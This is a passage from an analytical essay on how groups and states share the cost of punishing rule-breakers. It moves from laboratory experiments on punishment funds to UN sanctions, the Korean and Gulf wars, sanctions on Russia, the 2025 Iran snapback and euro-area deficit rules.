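*Social learning promotes institutions for governing the commons* (Sigmund, De Silva and colleagues, 2010) models a population whose members tend to copy whoever is doing best. Members can contribute to a joint project, free-ride on it, or stay out and earn a fixed amount. Some contributors also pay into a fund for punishing free-riders, while others punish them directly.

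If the fund fines only members who don't contribute to the project, those who contribute but don't pay into the fund do better than those who do both. The direct punishers then win, although cooperation breaks down from time to time and has to recover. If the fund also fines members who don't pay into it, those who do pay take over the population, and this outcome is very stable. Members earn less on average than under direct punishment, because they have to keep paying for the fund.

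Both methods fail in the model if members can't stay out of the project. If they can, people can withdraw once free-riders have ruined cooperation, and small groups of cooperators can then start again.

Zhang, Li and colleagues tested these predictions in *The evolution of sanctioning institutions* (2015) with 238 first-year students in Vienna. The students formed 18 groups of 12 to 14, and each group played 50 rounds of the Mutual Aid game. A player who gave 1 unit produced 3 units for the other players to share but got none of them.

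In every round, players chose to play a game without punishment, one with direct punishment or one with a punishment fund, or to sit out. In the game with direct punishment, a contributor paid 0.5 for each free-rider punished, and the free-rider lost 1. In the game with a fund, players could pay 0.5 into it in advance, and each offender lost 1 for every person who had paid.

In nine groups, the fund fined only players who gave no aid. In the other nine, it also fined players who gave aid but did not pay into the fund. Suppose ten people choose the game with a fund and nine of them pay into it. The tenth gives aid but saves 0.5 by not paying. That player keeps the 0.5 under the first rule but loses 9 under the second.

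| | Fund fines only those who give no aid | Fund also fines those who don't pay into it |
|---|---|---|
| Groups that settled on the fund | 0 of 9 | 6 of 9 |
| Players choosing the fund, round 1 | 31% | 36% |
| Players choosing the fund, round 50 | 19% | 63% |
| Decisions to pay, among those choosing the fund | 54 of 1,149 | 3,155 of 3,174 |
| Decisions to give aid, across all games | 48.9% | 88.2% |

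Players started out with similar preferences under both rules, so experience seems to have changed their minds. Direct punishment also did better than the model suggested. Three groups under each rule settled on it, although few of the people who chose it ever punished anyone. Under the second rule, only 9% of decisions in the direct punishment game were to punish, but free-riding stayed at 16%. Those who punished earned an average of 3.78 units a round, compared with 4.77 for those who gave aid but didn't punish.

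The experiment left out some of the dangers of both methods. Nobody could retaliate against a punisher, punish a contributor or bribe the fund.

### Voting for the fund

People who rarely punish non-punishers themselves might not want a fund that does it for them. Hilbe, Traulsen and colleagues (2014) studied this in *Democratic decisions establish stable authorities that overcome the paradox of second-order punishment*, with 25 groups of five students in Kiel. The students first tried a fund that punished people who didn't pay into it and one that didn't. With the fund that did, the share of cooperators rose from 61% to 97%, and average earnings rose from €0.63 to €0.86 a round.

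They then chose between the two funds in one of two ways. In ten groups, each person chose a fund every round and played only with those who had made the same choice. At first, most members in eight of these groups preferred the fund that let non-payers off, even though all ten groups had earned more under the stricter one. In a questionnaire, people said they had hoped that everyone would play fair and no fund would be needed. Some groups later changed their minds.

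The other 15 groups voted once, and the majority's choice bound everyone for 15 rounds. Twelve of these groups chose the stricter fund. Average earnings were €0.86 a round in the groups that voted and €0.64 in those where people chose individually.

Treaties are usually closer to the second arrangement. A majority of governments can't force the others to ratify a treaty, so the states that most want to avoid contributing to punishment can stay out. A vote could bind only states that had already agreed to accept majority decisions. Many had not in 1935, when each League member decided for itself whether to apply sanctions.

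### From students to states

In all the laboratory games, the experimenters' software collected the fines, so no player could refuse to pay. A state that withholds its share of a punishment fund could also ignore the fine for withholding it. The other members would then have to make it pay, perhaps by raising tariffs on its goods, and each might leave that to the rest. The Vienna experiment is good evidence that a fund needs the power to fine those who don't support it, but it doesn't show how a group of states could create that power.

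The fund was also unrealistically cheap. Each player paid 0.5 whether there was one offender or ten, and each offender's fine grew with the number of players who paid. A trade ban or a war usually costs more when the violator is large or there are several violators.

States can't easily stay out of the game either. A government can refuse to join a treaty, but it still faces any aggressor the treaty fails to stop. Zhang and colleagues make the same point about the climate, which nobody can opt out of. They think their main result might hold in such cases, but in Sigmund and colleagues' model, free-riders take over when participation is compulsory.

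States differ in power much more than the group members in the Zurich experiment did, where punishing cost the weak members only 10 units more than the strong one. The roles also changed at random each round, so everyone had a turn at being strong. A great power would be asked to punish every time, and its voters might tire of it. The experimenters also never let the strong member be the thief.

Larger groups are also likely to contain more members who don't cooperate. *Cultural evolution in the laboratory* describes a game in which no single player could punish severely enough to deter free-riding. Most groups of five had no free-riders, while groups of ten nearly always had some. A treaty with several dozen members would probably have some too.

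Other differences may favour states. Players in Vienna were anonymous and had 15 seconds to choose their next game, while governments know one another's records and have advisers to warn them about long-run consequences. But students' habits may not even carry over to other people. In *Trust, Punishment, and Cooperation Across 18 Societies*, Balliet and Van Lange note evidence that punishment works better in some societies than in others.

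In 1935, Greece and Romania wanted the countries punishing Italy to be compensated, but paying punishers carries a risk. *Profitable third-party punishment destabilizes cooperation* reports an experiment with 950 people. Some players were told that whoever punished them would receive a bonus, and this undermined cooperation. Repaying a country for lost exports is different from letting it profit, but a treaty that paid too generously could make its members suspect one another's motives.

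The threat of punishment can also reassure people who would cooperate if they thought others would. Shinada and Yamagishi (2007), in *Punishing free riders*, gave students in Japan 800 yen each and let them contribute to two other players. The students gave an average of 240 yen when nobody could be punished, 346 when only they could be punished, and 435 when all three players could be. Their own risk of punishment was the same in the last two cases, so the extra 89 yen came from expecting more of the others. In 1935, Britain's ministers doubted that other League members would fight beside the British fleet.

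## Who has paid for punishment since 1945?

In 1945, the founders of the United Nations changed the League's design in two main ways. The Security Council, rather than each member, now judges whether a state has broken the peace. Members also agree, under Article 25 of the Charter, to carry out the Council's decisions, so a government can't lawfully stay out of a trade ban by disputing the finding.

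| | The League in 1935 | The UN Charter |
|---|---|---|
| Who finds a breach | Each member for itself | The Security Council |
| Trade sanctions | Proposals that each government could decline | Binding on all members if the Council so decides |
| Armed force | The Council could recommend contributions | The Council may use force, with troops that members promise by agreement |
| Who can block action | Nobody, but each member could stay out | Any of the five permanent members |
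| Members that lose by taking part | Mutual support | Mutual assistance, and a right to consult the Council |

The permanent members of the Security Council are the United States, Britain, France, China and Russia (until 1991, the Soviet Union), and any of them can veto a decision to punish. A party to a dispute must abstain when the Council votes on a peaceful settlement, but not when it votes on sanctions or force. A permanent member can therefore veto its own punishment as well as that of its friends.

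Article 50 of the UN Charter gives countries harmed by sanctions against another state the right to consult the Security Council "with regard to a solution". The Charter doesn't promise them compensation, which the League had also refused to promise in 1935.

### Forces under Article 43

Binding decisions were meant to cover trade, and Article 43 dealt with troops. Members undertook to make forces available to the Council "on its call", under agreements that would fix their numbers, types and readiness. This was close to pool punishment, because governments would have committed their troops before anyone had broken the peace.

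No government has ever concluded an Article 43 agreement to provide forces to the UN Security Council. Levin (2024), in *A Primer on Articles 43–47 of the U.N. Charter*, traces the failure to 1947, when the chiefs of staff of the permanent members tried to draft the general rules. They agreed on 25 of 41 articles but disagreed about how much each country should give. The Soviet Union wanted contributions of equal strength and composition, while the other four wanted "comparable" ones, so that each country could send what it had. The United States argued that countries with small armed forces could never match the great powers and would drop out of an equal scheme.

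They were arguing about shares of a burden, but this wasn't free-riding, because the Soviet Union didn't want its rivals to send more, fearing they would gain a military advantage. Levin mentions another explanation, that governments didn't want to give up control of their own troops.

After the Cold War, Russia became the permanent member keenest to revive Article 43, while Britain and the United States held back. The item came off the Council's list of pending matters in 1997, according to the United Nations' record of its practice. Levin thinks the Council could still open negotiations by a procedural vote, to which the veto doesn't apply.

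The Security Council has no forces of its own, so it authorises volunteers to act, and each government decides whether to fight after seeing how strong the violator is. Levin counts only three operations, in Korea, Kuwait and Libya, in which the Council has authorised a coalition to enforce peace. Libya in 2011 was a civil war, so only Korea and Kuwait resemble what collective security promised.

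### Korea, 1950–53

North Korean troops crossed into South Korea on 25 June 1950. Observers from a UN commission in South Korea had just toured the border and found the South Korean army deployed for defence. The Soviet Union blamed the South, but few governments outside its bloc believed this.

The Council could act only because the Soviet delegate was boycotting its meetings over the exclusion of Communist China from the UN. On 27 June it recommended that members help South Korea repel the attack. The recommendation was not binding, and sixteen of some sixty members sent combat troops.

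| Troops under UN Command, July 1953 | Number (approximate) |
|---|---|
| South Korea | 591,000 |
| United States | 302,000 |
| Britain | 14,000 |
| The other fourteen countries | 25,000 |

In the Korean War, the United States provided nearly nine-tenths of the foreign troops and equipped many of the smaller contingents. More than 36,000 of its troops died, and nobody repaid it on a comparable scale. South Korea, which had been invaded, supplied more soldiers than all the foreign contingents combined.

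This looks like a privileged group, in which one member gains enough from punishment to bear most of the burden. President Truman later recalled thinking of Manchuria, Ethiopia and Austria in the 1930s, when the democracies had let aggressors go ahead, and fearing a third world war if they did the same in Korea. In the terms of Thompson's game, he expected a large loss from ignoring the violation.

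Some of the smaller contributions were more than token ones for the countries that made them. Ethiopia, which League members had failed to save in 1936, sent a battalion of about 1,300 men. Still, most UN members sent no troops, and the arrangement depended on one government's view of its own interests.

The limits of collective action in Korea became clear when China entered the war in late 1950. The Soviet delegate had returned to the Security Council by then and could block any action there, so the matter went to the General Assembly, where every member has a vote. In February 1951 the Assembly found that China had engaged in aggression, and in May it recommended an embargo on arms and strategic materials. No member took over a large part of the American burden, though the enemy was now far stronger.

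### Iraq's chemical weapons, 1983–88

Iraq used poison gas against Iran in a war that Iraq had started in 1980. The Geneva Protocol of 1925, which both countries had joined, bans the use of chemical weapons but sets no penalty.

In March 1984 the UN Secretary-General sent four specialists to Iran. They examined patients and unexploded bombs and found mustard gas and the nerve agent tabun. Their report didn't name the user, and neither did the Security Council president's statement condemning the use of chemical weapons. In 1986 another UN mission concluded that Iraqi forces had used chemical weapons against Iranian forces, and this time the Council's statement named Iraq.

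By then members had detected the violation and established who was responsible, but the Council imposed no sanctions. In March 1988 Iraqi aircraft attacked the Kurdish town of Halabja with gas and killed several thousand people, mostly civilians. In a resolution in May, the Council condemned the use of chemical weapons and asked both sides to refrain from it. In another resolution in August, days after a ceasefire took effect, it promised to consider "appropriate and effective measures" if anyone used such weapons again.

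Some governments took steps that required little sacrifice. The United States restricted exports of certain chemicals to Iran and Iraq in 1984, and the next year it joined other suppliers in the Australia Group, which co-ordinates such controls. The controls made it harder for Iraq to buy ingredients but did little to penalise it for what it had already done. In September 1988 the US Senate voted for economic sanctions on Iraq, but the Reagan administration opposed the bill and it never became law.

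Free-riding explains little of why no dominant state paid to punish Iraq. The Soviet Union and France were selling Iraq arms, and the United States was giving it intelligence about Iranian forces, because none of them wanted Iran to win. If another country had offered to punish Iraq at its own expense, they would probably have objected. Iranian soldiers and Iraqi Kurds suffered the harm from Iraq's violation. There were no general sanctions, so nobody needed compensation for applying them.

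### The cost of the 1991 war

Iraq invaded Kuwait on 2 August 1990, and four days later the Council imposed a binding embargo on nearly all trade with Iraq. League members had taken more than six weeks to begin sanctions against Italy. In November the Council voted twelve to two, with China abstaining, to authorise members to use "all necessary means" to free Kuwait.

The United States sent more than half a million troops, led the war that drove Iraq out in early 1991, and asked its allies to help pay for it. *Persian Gulf* (1991), a report by the US Congress's audit agency, GAO, found that allied countries had pledged about $54 billion in cash and in kind and had paid 94% of it by mid-November 1991. GAO's *Operations Desert Shield/Storm* (1992) reported that the total received had reached $53.7 billion by April 1992.

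Time reported that Sean O'Keefe, the Pentagon's comptroller, expected the war and its aftermath to cost $60 billion. On that estimate, allies repaid about 90% of the cost. GAO's auditors also found that the cash pledges came to $48.3 billion, almost $800 million more than the extra money the American budget would need for the operation.

Both comparisons somewhat overstate the allies' share of the burden. They cover the added cost of the operation but leave out decades of American spending on the ships, aircraft and training that made it possible. About $5.6 billion of the contributions came in kind, and American officials generally had to rely on the donors' own valuations. Payments also could not make up for soldiers killed. Even so, no earlier case comes close to this level of repayment.

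Saudi Arabia and Kuwait together gave about $33 billion towards the 1991 Gulf War, Japan $10 billion, Germany $6.5 billion and the United Arab Emirates $4 billion. Over 60% of this money came from the country Iraq had invaded and the neighbour that most feared being next. They were paying for their own safety, which is a private benefit as well as a public one. Japan and Germany are better evidence of burden-sharing, since neither faced an Iraqi attack. But they too had a particular stake in the security of Gulf oil, a benefit that Hinkley (1991) examined in a thesis on how to share the war's costs.

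The United States had unusual means of collecting contributions. Several contributors depended on it for their defence, and it could tell a rich ally that wouldn't send troops to send money instead. Allies contributed both money and troops, and GAO recorded that 31 countries sent military forces to the region. The United States also gave favours in return for support and forgave large debts, much as the sanctioner does in Thompson's game.

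A dominant state again did most of the fighting, but this time others paid most of the extra cost. This arrangement resulted from lobbying during the crisis, and nothing in the Charter would have produced it.

### What countries received under Article 50

The embargo on Iraq hurt countries that traded with it, and twenty-one of them, starting with Jordan, asked the Council for help under Article 50. The United Nations' *Report of the Secretary-General prepared pursuant to the note by the President* (1993) reviews earlier requests.

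In 1966 the UN Security Council imposed sanctions on Southern Rhodesia, where a white minority government had declared independence from Britain. Portugal demanded compensation the next year for losses in Mozambique, then its colony, and Malawi asked for consultations. The Council took no specific action on either request.

Zambia fared better. It was landlocked and had traded through Rhodesia, so complying with the sanctions meant finding other roads, railways and ports. In 1973 the Council sent a mission with six experts to estimate the cost, then appealed for money. The first appeal raised enough to cover that year's capital costs. But in later years the UN's Economic and Social Council repeatedly expressed concern that the aid fell short of Zambia's needs. Mozambique cut its trade with Rhodesia in 1976, after becoming independent, and invoked Article 50. It also received less aid than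 it needed.

All this aid was voluntary, so each rich member could leave it to the rest.

The Gulf crisis drew much larger sums. According to GAO, the European Community and 24 countries pledged about $16.1 billion in economic aid to Turkey, Jordan, Egypt and others that the embargo had hurt. Donors still decided whom to help and by how much, and a country's losses did not entitle it to a particular amount. Turkey, Jordan and Egypt were also very important to the coalition's strategy.

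After the war, Iraq paid compensation for damage caused by its invasion, but not for the cost of the sanctions. A levy on its oil exports financed the United Nations Compensation Commission, which awarded $52.4 billion to people, companies and governments. The last payment came in January 2022, after nearly 31 years, according to the Commission's *Letter dated 10 February 2022 from the President of the Governing Council* (2022). The Commission's rules excluded losses caused by the trade embargo, so an exporter in a third country that had lost its Iraqi customers could not claim.

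The Secretary-General had recommended in 1992 that the Council set up permanent arrangements, involving the international financial institutions, to "insulate" states from such losses. He said this was fair and would also encourage states to co-operate. Five years later, another United Nations report repeated a request for "innovative and practical measures of assistance", which suggests that members had still not agreed on any.

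### Do sanctions coalitions hold together?

Most sanctions since 1945 have lacked a binding UN decision. *Bargaining, Enforcement, and Multilateral Sanctions* (Drezner 2000) examined why sanctions with many participants didn't seem to work better than those that one country imposed alone. It used an existing collection of cases from 1914 to 1990, with trade figures from 1950 onwards. The collection uses a four-step scale to grade how much co-operation the leading country obtained from others.

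| Co-operation with the leading country | Observations | Share | Share of the target's trade with all participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61 | 55.5% | 18.0% |
| Minor | 24 | 21.8% | 20.3% |
| Modest | 15 | 13.6% | 38.2% |
| Significant | 10 | 9.1% | 56.2% |

Only ten of the 110 observations showed significant co-operation. Many sanctions grew out of quarrels that other countries had no stake in, so the rest cannot all be put down to free-riding. Still, the League's sanctions, with fifty participants, were far from typical.

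Drezner tested three explanations for the poor record of joint sanctions. The first was that leading countries seek partners mainly in the hardest disputes. If so, co-operation should have been more common in disputes over territory or between hostile states, but he found no statistically significant difference. The second was that partners unite around a principle, such as respect for borders, and then can't compromise with the target. Sanctions that appealed to territorial sovereignty should then have lasted longer, but they didn't.

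The evidence was stronger for the third explanation, that coalitions break down once sanctions have begun. More co-operation was associated with smaller concessions from the target when no international organisation supported the sanctions, but with larger concessions when one did.

Drezner concluded that the breakdown came less from smuggling, in which firms trade in secret while their governments look away, than from what he called backsliding, in which governments join openly and later leave openly. If smuggling had been the main problem, large coalitions without an organisation should have done the target little economic harm. But the target lost an average of 3.27% of national income when such coalitions had significant co-operation, against 1.04% when one country acted alone.

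The United States imposed a grain embargo on the Soviet Union in January 1980, after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. Canada, Australia, Argentina and the European Community promised not to replace the lost American sales. Within days the Soviet Union offered Argentina 25% more than the market price, and Argentina withdrew its promise. Australia and Canada then began selling more as well. The Soviet Union imported a record 31 million tonnes that year, and President Reagan lifted the embargo in 1981.

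Every exporter could see what Argentina was doing, and Drezner writes that they all thought they would be better off if the Soviet Union was punished. But each time an exporter left the embargo, the others had less reason to stay. A target that expects exporters to leave can wait for the embargo to weaken.

According to Drezner, an organisation helps by reassuring members that the others will stay, giving governments an answer to domestic critics, and passing payments to wavering members. He doubts that it works by punishing members that leave, because a coalition has little reason to carry out that threat once they have left.

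His figures support the warning about loose coalitions more strongly than the praise of organisations. In his statistical model, where a higher score means larger concessions, a coalition with significant co-operation but no organisation's support scores about 1.8 below a country acting alone. Adding up his coefficients for the same coalition with an organisation's support puts it only about 0.5 above a country acting alone, and one of those coefficients is too imprecise to distinguish from zero. Organisations supported sanctions in only 24 episodes, and they may have chosen those in which members were already determined to act.

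UN support didn't stop smuggling either. After the Council banned trade with Serbia and Montenegro in 1992, more than a thousand loaded trucks a week passed between Macedonia and Serbia, according to a press report that Drezner cites. Macedonia, which depended heavily on that trade, was another country with much to lose and little assurance of help.

### What followed detected violations in the 1990s

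Support for the sanctions on Iraq declined even though an organisation backed them. Roberts studied what happened in Iraq and North Korea after inspectors found illegal weapons programmes, and called it a "largely sordid story" of enforcers who lacked the capability or the will.

The Council was united at first. After the 1991 war it required Iraq to give up its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons before sanctions could end, and for several years it supported its inspectors against Iraqi obstruction. Then some permanent members wanted to resume the oil trade. Russia and others also suspected that the United States would keep the sanctions as long as Saddam Hussein ruled, whatever the inspectors found, and American leaders hinted as much. Iraq then had less reason to comply, and other governments had a reason to stop helping. By early 2001 no inspector from the UN's new inspection body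 had entered Iraq, countries were steadily abandoning the sanctions, and the United States and Britain were patrolling the no-fly zones alone.

American investigators who searched Iraq after the 2003 invasion found that it had destroyed its chemical stockpile in 1991 and hadn't restarted its nuclear programme. The sanctions and inspections had apparently achieved more than Roberts and most governments believed, even as the coalition broke up. The case is a poor guide to what would happen under perfect detection, because by the end nobody outside Iraq knew for certain what weapons it had.

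The evidence that North Korea had breached the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty was firmer. China ruled out sanctions, and in 1994 the United States negotiated a deal under which North Korea would freeze its nuclear programme in return for energy supplies and reactors. Robert Gallucci, the chief American negotiator, credited sanctions with helping to persuade North Korea. China accepted the deal but, in Roberts's account, gave it little political or economic support. This comes closer to free-riding, because China benefited from a calmer peninsula while others paid for the fuel and reactors. The deal collapsed in 2002. The Council imposed binding sanctions after North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

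Roberts also looked at the Indian and Pakistani nuclear tests of 1998. The two countries had never joined the treaty, so they hadn't broken it, but the tests were public and undisputed. All five permanent members called for restraint, but the United States found little or no support when it sought economic penalties.

Roberts explains this record mainly by what the great powers wanted. Russia was defining its role by its distance from Washington, China objected on principle to interference in other countries' affairs, and American interest in the UN came and went. Only the wish to trade with Iraq looks much like free-riding.

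### Russia's invasion of Ukraine

Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine on 24 February 2022, and there was no doubt about who had crossed the border. The next day it vetoed a Security Council resolution deploring the attack. On 2 March the General Assembly demanded that Russia withdraw, by 141 votes to 5, with 35 abstentions.

After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, roughly forty governments imposed substantial sanctions. They included the United States, Canada, Britain, the members of the European Union, Switzerland, Japan, South Korea and Australia. These governments froze about $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves, cut large banks off from international payments and banned the export of many technologies. About a hundred other countries, among them Brazil, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates, voted against the invasion but did not seriously join the sanctions.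 In 1935, by contrast, nearly every League member that accepted the verdict on Italy also accepted at least some sanctions.

Some of those hundred could do Russia little harm and had much to lose from more expensive fuel, grain and fertiliser. They couldn't invoke Article 50, which covers only measures the Security Council has taken. Others profited. The United Arab Emirates became a centre for trading Russian oil, and Turkey bought large amounts of Russian fuel.

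The European Union banned imports of Russian crude by sea in December 2022, and most of the diverted oil went to India and China. Russia had supplied about 2% of India's oil imports before the war, and by 2023 it supplied more than a third, at a discount. Calling India and China free-riders assumes they wanted Russia punished, which is doubtful because both abstained when the UN General Assembly voted to condemn the invasion.

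The sanctioning governments had also left this outlet open on purpose, because they feared that removing Russian oil from the world market would raise prices for their own voters. The Group of Seven, a forum of rich democracies, therefore let its shippers and insurers handle oil bound for other countries as long as it sold for no more than $60 a barrel. Like the League in 1935, these governments chose a penalty partly to limit the harm to themselves.

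The European Union compensated its members mostly through exemptions. Hungary, Slovakia and the Czech Republic depended on Russian oil delivered by pipeline, so the ban excluded pipeline oil. An exemption costs other members no money, but it weakens the sanction, and Hungary and Slovakia were still using theirs three years later.

In August 2025 the United States added a 25% tariff on Indian goods because India was buying Russian oil. China bought more but faced no such tariff. In October the United States put sanctions on Rosneft and Lukoil, Russia's two largest oil companies. It dropped the Indian tariff in February 2026 as part of a trade deal.

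No foreign government sent its army to fight Russia on Ukraine's side, since that would have risked a nuclear war. Ukrainians did the fighting, and other countries supplied weapons and money. By the end of 2024 the United States had allocated about €114 billion in aid and European countries and institutions about €132 billion, according to the Kiel Institute, a German economic research body. The United States was by far the largest single donor, though it didn't dominate as it had in Korea. Countries near Russia, such as Estonia and Denmark, gave much larger shares of their national income than Spain or Italy, which is consistent with the threat weakening with distance.

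The risk of relying on one large contributor became clear in 2025, when a new American administration approved almost no new aid to Ukraine. Instead, it sold European allies weapons for Ukraine. Support continued because European governments raised their own contributions, but they had to find the money at short notice.

One possible source was Russia itself. The Group of Seven had already agreed in 2024 to lend Ukraine $50 billion and recover it from the earnings on Russia's frozen reserves. In 2025 the European Commission proposed a much larger loan based on the reserves themselves. Euroclear, a securities depository in Brussels, held most of them. Belgium refused to agree unless the other members guaranteed to share the losses, without limit, if Russia sued or retaliated.

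They wouldn't give that guarantee. In December 2025 the Union's leaders decided to borrow €90 billion on the markets for Ukraine instead, and Hungary, Slovakia and the Czech Republic agreed on condition that they bear none of the cost.

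## Can a treaty make the decision to punish automatic?

In the 1980s the Security Council knew that Iraq had used poison gas and never ordered a penalty. One way to prevent such inaction is to agree on the response before anyone breaks the rule. A treaty can make three things automatic.

| What is automatic | How it works | What a government can still do |
|---|---|---|
| The duty to punish | A violation obliges every member to act, as under Article 16 of the Covenant | Deny that there was a violation, or delay |
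| The decision | The penalty is ordered unless members act to stop it | Ignore the order |
| The execution | The penalty takes effect without any member having to act | Use an override, if there is one |

The League's members escaped their automatic duty by agreeing in 1921 that each could judge for itself whether a breach had occurred. An automatic decision is harder to escape in that way, because the order to punish stands even if some members dispute the breach. The Security Council has tried automatic decisions with Iran, and the European Union with its members' budgets.

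### How the snapback reversed the veto

In 2015 Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme, and strict inspections, in a deal with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China. In return, Security Council Resolution 2231 lifted the UN sanctions on Iran. If Iran later broke the deal, Russia or China could be expected to veto any proposal to bring them back. The negotiators' answer was a procedure known as the snapback. Sievers and Daws (2015), in *Will the Iran Plan of Action “snapback” provision have a wider impact*, reprint the two paragraphs that created it. It had four steps:

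1. A party to the deal notifies the Council that it believes another party has seriously failed to keep its commitments. It needs nobody's agreement to do so.
2. The Council must vote within 30 days on a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted. If no member proposes one within ten days, the Council's president has to.
3. Like any resolution of substance, this one needs nine of the fifteen votes and no veto.
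4. If the Council doesn't adopt it, the old sanctions apply again from midnight, Greenwich time, after the thirtieth day.

| | Ordinary vote | Snapback |
|---|---|---|
| Members vote on | Bringing the sanctions back | Keeping them lifted |
| If a permanent member vetoes | They stay lifted | They return |
| If the Council adopts nothing | They stay lifted | They return |

The snapback let a single permanent member bring the sanctions back, whereas under the ordinary rule any of the five could have blocked their return.

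The snapback also guarded against renegotiation, because Iran could avoid sanctions only if the United States, Britain and France all agreed. Each of them can also veto any later resolution to lift the restored sanctions.

John Bolton, a former American ambassador to the UN, objected that other countries could one day use a snapback to get around an American veto. Sievers and Daws reply that all five permanent members had to accept this snapback, and that any of them could veto a future one. The need for their consent also limits the device. Russia and China agreed to it when an Iranian breach was hypothetical and they wanted the deal, but a permanent member is unlikely to agree to a snapback against itself.

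### Pulling the trigger

The United States was the first to try the snapback. It had left the nuclear deal in 2018, but in August 2020 it argued that Resolution 2231 still listed it as a participant. Thirteen of the other fourteen Council members disagreed, including Britain and France. The American government declared the sanctions restored that September, but almost every other government ignored the declaration.

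Iran began exceeding the deal's limits in 2019, in response to the American withdrawal. On 28 August 2025 Britain, France and Germany notified the Council of serious Iranian breaches. Resolution 2231 was due to expire on 18 October, so they had little time left. Britain offered to support an extension if Iran co-operated with inspectors again, addressed concerns about its enriched uranium and returned to serious negotiations.

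The Council voted on 19 September on whether to keep the sanctions lifted. The United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief* records four votes in favour (Algeria, China, Pakistan and Russia), nine against and two abstentions. The resolution was five votes short, so it would have failed even if no member had a veto. Reversing the question still mattered, because a proposal to bring the sanctions back might have won the nine votes it needed, but Russia or China would almost certainly have vetoed it.

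A week later, Russia and China proposed extending Resolution 2231 by six months and lost by the same count. The sanctions returned at the end of 27 September, thirty days after the notification, without a vote to reimpose them.

### Why Russia and China deny that the sanctions returned

On 26 September the Russian delegate told the Council that "there has been no snapback and there will be no snapback", according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Extending Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action*. In Fu, Iravani and Polyanskiy's *Letter dated 18 October 2025*, the ambassadors of China, Iran and Russia argued that the three European governments had no right to use the snapback, because they had stopped keeping their side of the deal and had skipped its dispute procedure. If the ambassadors are right, Resolution 2231 expired on schedule and the sanctions ended for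 good.

The argument about procedure has some merit. *UN Sanctions on Iran* (Sedehi, 2026) explains that under the deal, a complaint was to go to a joint commission, then foreign ministers, then an advisory board before it reached the Council. The Europeans began this process in 2020, but the commission never met. They had earlier told Iran that it could not cut back its commitments without first going through the same steps. Britain answered that Resolution 2231 required only a notification from a party that believed there had been a breach.

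No court has ruled on this. The UN Secretariat treats the sanctions as restored and has reposted the sanctions list on its website. Russia has asked the Secretariat to remove the announcement. An automatic decision stops members from arguing about whether to punish, but they can still argue about whether anyone has validly triggered it. A government that wants to keep trading with Iran can now cite a legal opinion from two permanent members.

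### The vetoes of the expert panels

Resolution 2231 reversed only the vote on the sanctions themselves. The decisions needed to make them work still followed the ordinary rules.

A committee of all fifteen Council members is supposed to oversee the sanctions on Iran. Sedehi points out that any member can block a decision by objecting within ten days, and that even the agenda requires consensus. Russia and China can therefore stop the committee from adding companies to the sanctions list or dealing with reported violations. The committee has no rule for what Sievers and Daws call negative consensus, in which a decision stands unless every member rejects it. Some other sanctions committees have occasionally used it.

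The snapback also revived a panel of experts to report on who was breaking the sanctions. UN Secretary-General António Guterres proposed its members, but the Council never approved them, because appointments need consensus too. The panel's mandate was due to expire on 26 September 2026, and renewing it required an ordinary resolution. The Associated Press' *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts to keep monitoring* (2026) reports that on 17 September eleven members voted for renewal and Pakistan and Somalia abstained, but Russia and China vetoed the resolution.

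Russia had done the same to the panel on North Korea in March 2024, though with a weaker legal excuse because, as Kenyon (2026) notes in *Russia and China Block Panel of Experts on Iran*, nobody disputed that those sanctions were in force. That panel had been working for years and had documented Russia's own violations in its last report. The American delegate said in 2026 that Russia and China were again trying to prevent reports about themselves. She represented an opponent of both countries, but the North Korean case makes her accusation plausible.

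Both vetoes left the sanctions in place but removed the UN's means of finding out who ignored them. Such a panel detects failures to punish, and a treaty cannot address second-order free-riding without a way to find them.

A UN monitoring panel ended by a veto can be partly replaced. After the veto over North Korea sanctions monitoring, eleven governments, including the United States, Japan and South Korea, set up their own monitoring team. By 1 October 2026 the United States was seeking something similar for Iran, according to The National's *US pushes for new UN multilateral body to monitor Iran sanctions* (2026). Governments that distrust Washington will find such a team easier to dismiss than a UN panel.

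### Who applies the sanctions on Iran?

UN sanctions don't stop a shipment until a government makes them part of its own law, as SBS's *What to know about UN's 'snapback' sanctions on Iran* explains. The European Union did this within two days and also restored its own sanctions. Ten other European countries, including Norway, Serbia and Ukraine, aligned with an EU decision of the same date, according to the Council of the EU (2025). Britain announced that it was preparing a new sanctions programme. The United States already had much heavier sanctions.

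Russia and China do not recognise the restored sanctions, and JURIST's *UN Security Council revives Iran sanctions after breaches of nuclear non-proliferation treaty* reports that they intended to keep trading with Iran. In June 2026 France, Britain, the United States, Bahrain, Denmark, Greece, Latvia and the United Arab Emirates called on all UN members to apply the sanctions in full, according to Arab News' *Arab, Western powers sound alarm over Iran nuclear stockpile* (2026). Iran had attacked Bahrain and the Emirates in the war that began earlier that year.

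It is much harder to say what most other countries are doing. In January 1936 the League's experts could count how many governments had each sanction in force. The panel that might have made such a count for Iran never met. In June 2026 the United States complained that two members were blocking even the committee's regular report to the Council.

Most of the governments known to be applying the sanctions had little left to lose from doing so. European companies had already given up much of their Iranian business under American pressure, and the law firm Debevoise expected the sanctions to have relatively little practical effect on international business (*United Nations, European Union and United Kingdom Reimposed Sanctions on Iran*, 2025). The restored measures mainly cover arms, missiles, nuclear technology and frozen assets, and they don't ban Iran's oil exports. The sanctions' return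 was therefore a weak test of whether an automatic decision can get reluctant states to make sacrifices.

Russia and China were not free-riding either, since they tried to stop others from even monitoring the sanctions. Both would lose from effective sanctions, because Russia has received Iranian-designed attack drones for its war in Ukraine and China buys large amounts of Iranian oil.

### Fines for budget deficits

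Countries that use the euro have promised to keep their budget deficits below 3% of national income. They have a common interest in this, because one government's heavy borrowing can unsettle the currency and leave others to finance a rescue. The Union's statistical office publishes the deficits, so the violations are usually public. (Greece misreported its figures for years, but nobody seriously disputed that France and Germany broke the limit in 2003, or Spain and Portugal in 2015.)

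These deficits are very different from war, but they help separate the decision to punish from the burden of carrying out the punishment. Countries that impose a fine give up almost nothing, since they lose no exports and risk no soldiers. If they still won't impose one, that burden can't be the reason.

In 1995 Germany's finance minister, Theo Waigel, proposed automatic fines for countries with excessive deficits. France and others wanted ministers to keep the decision. Under the Stability and Growth Pact of 1997, finance ministers had to approve each step towards a fine by a qualified majority, with votes weighted roughly by population.

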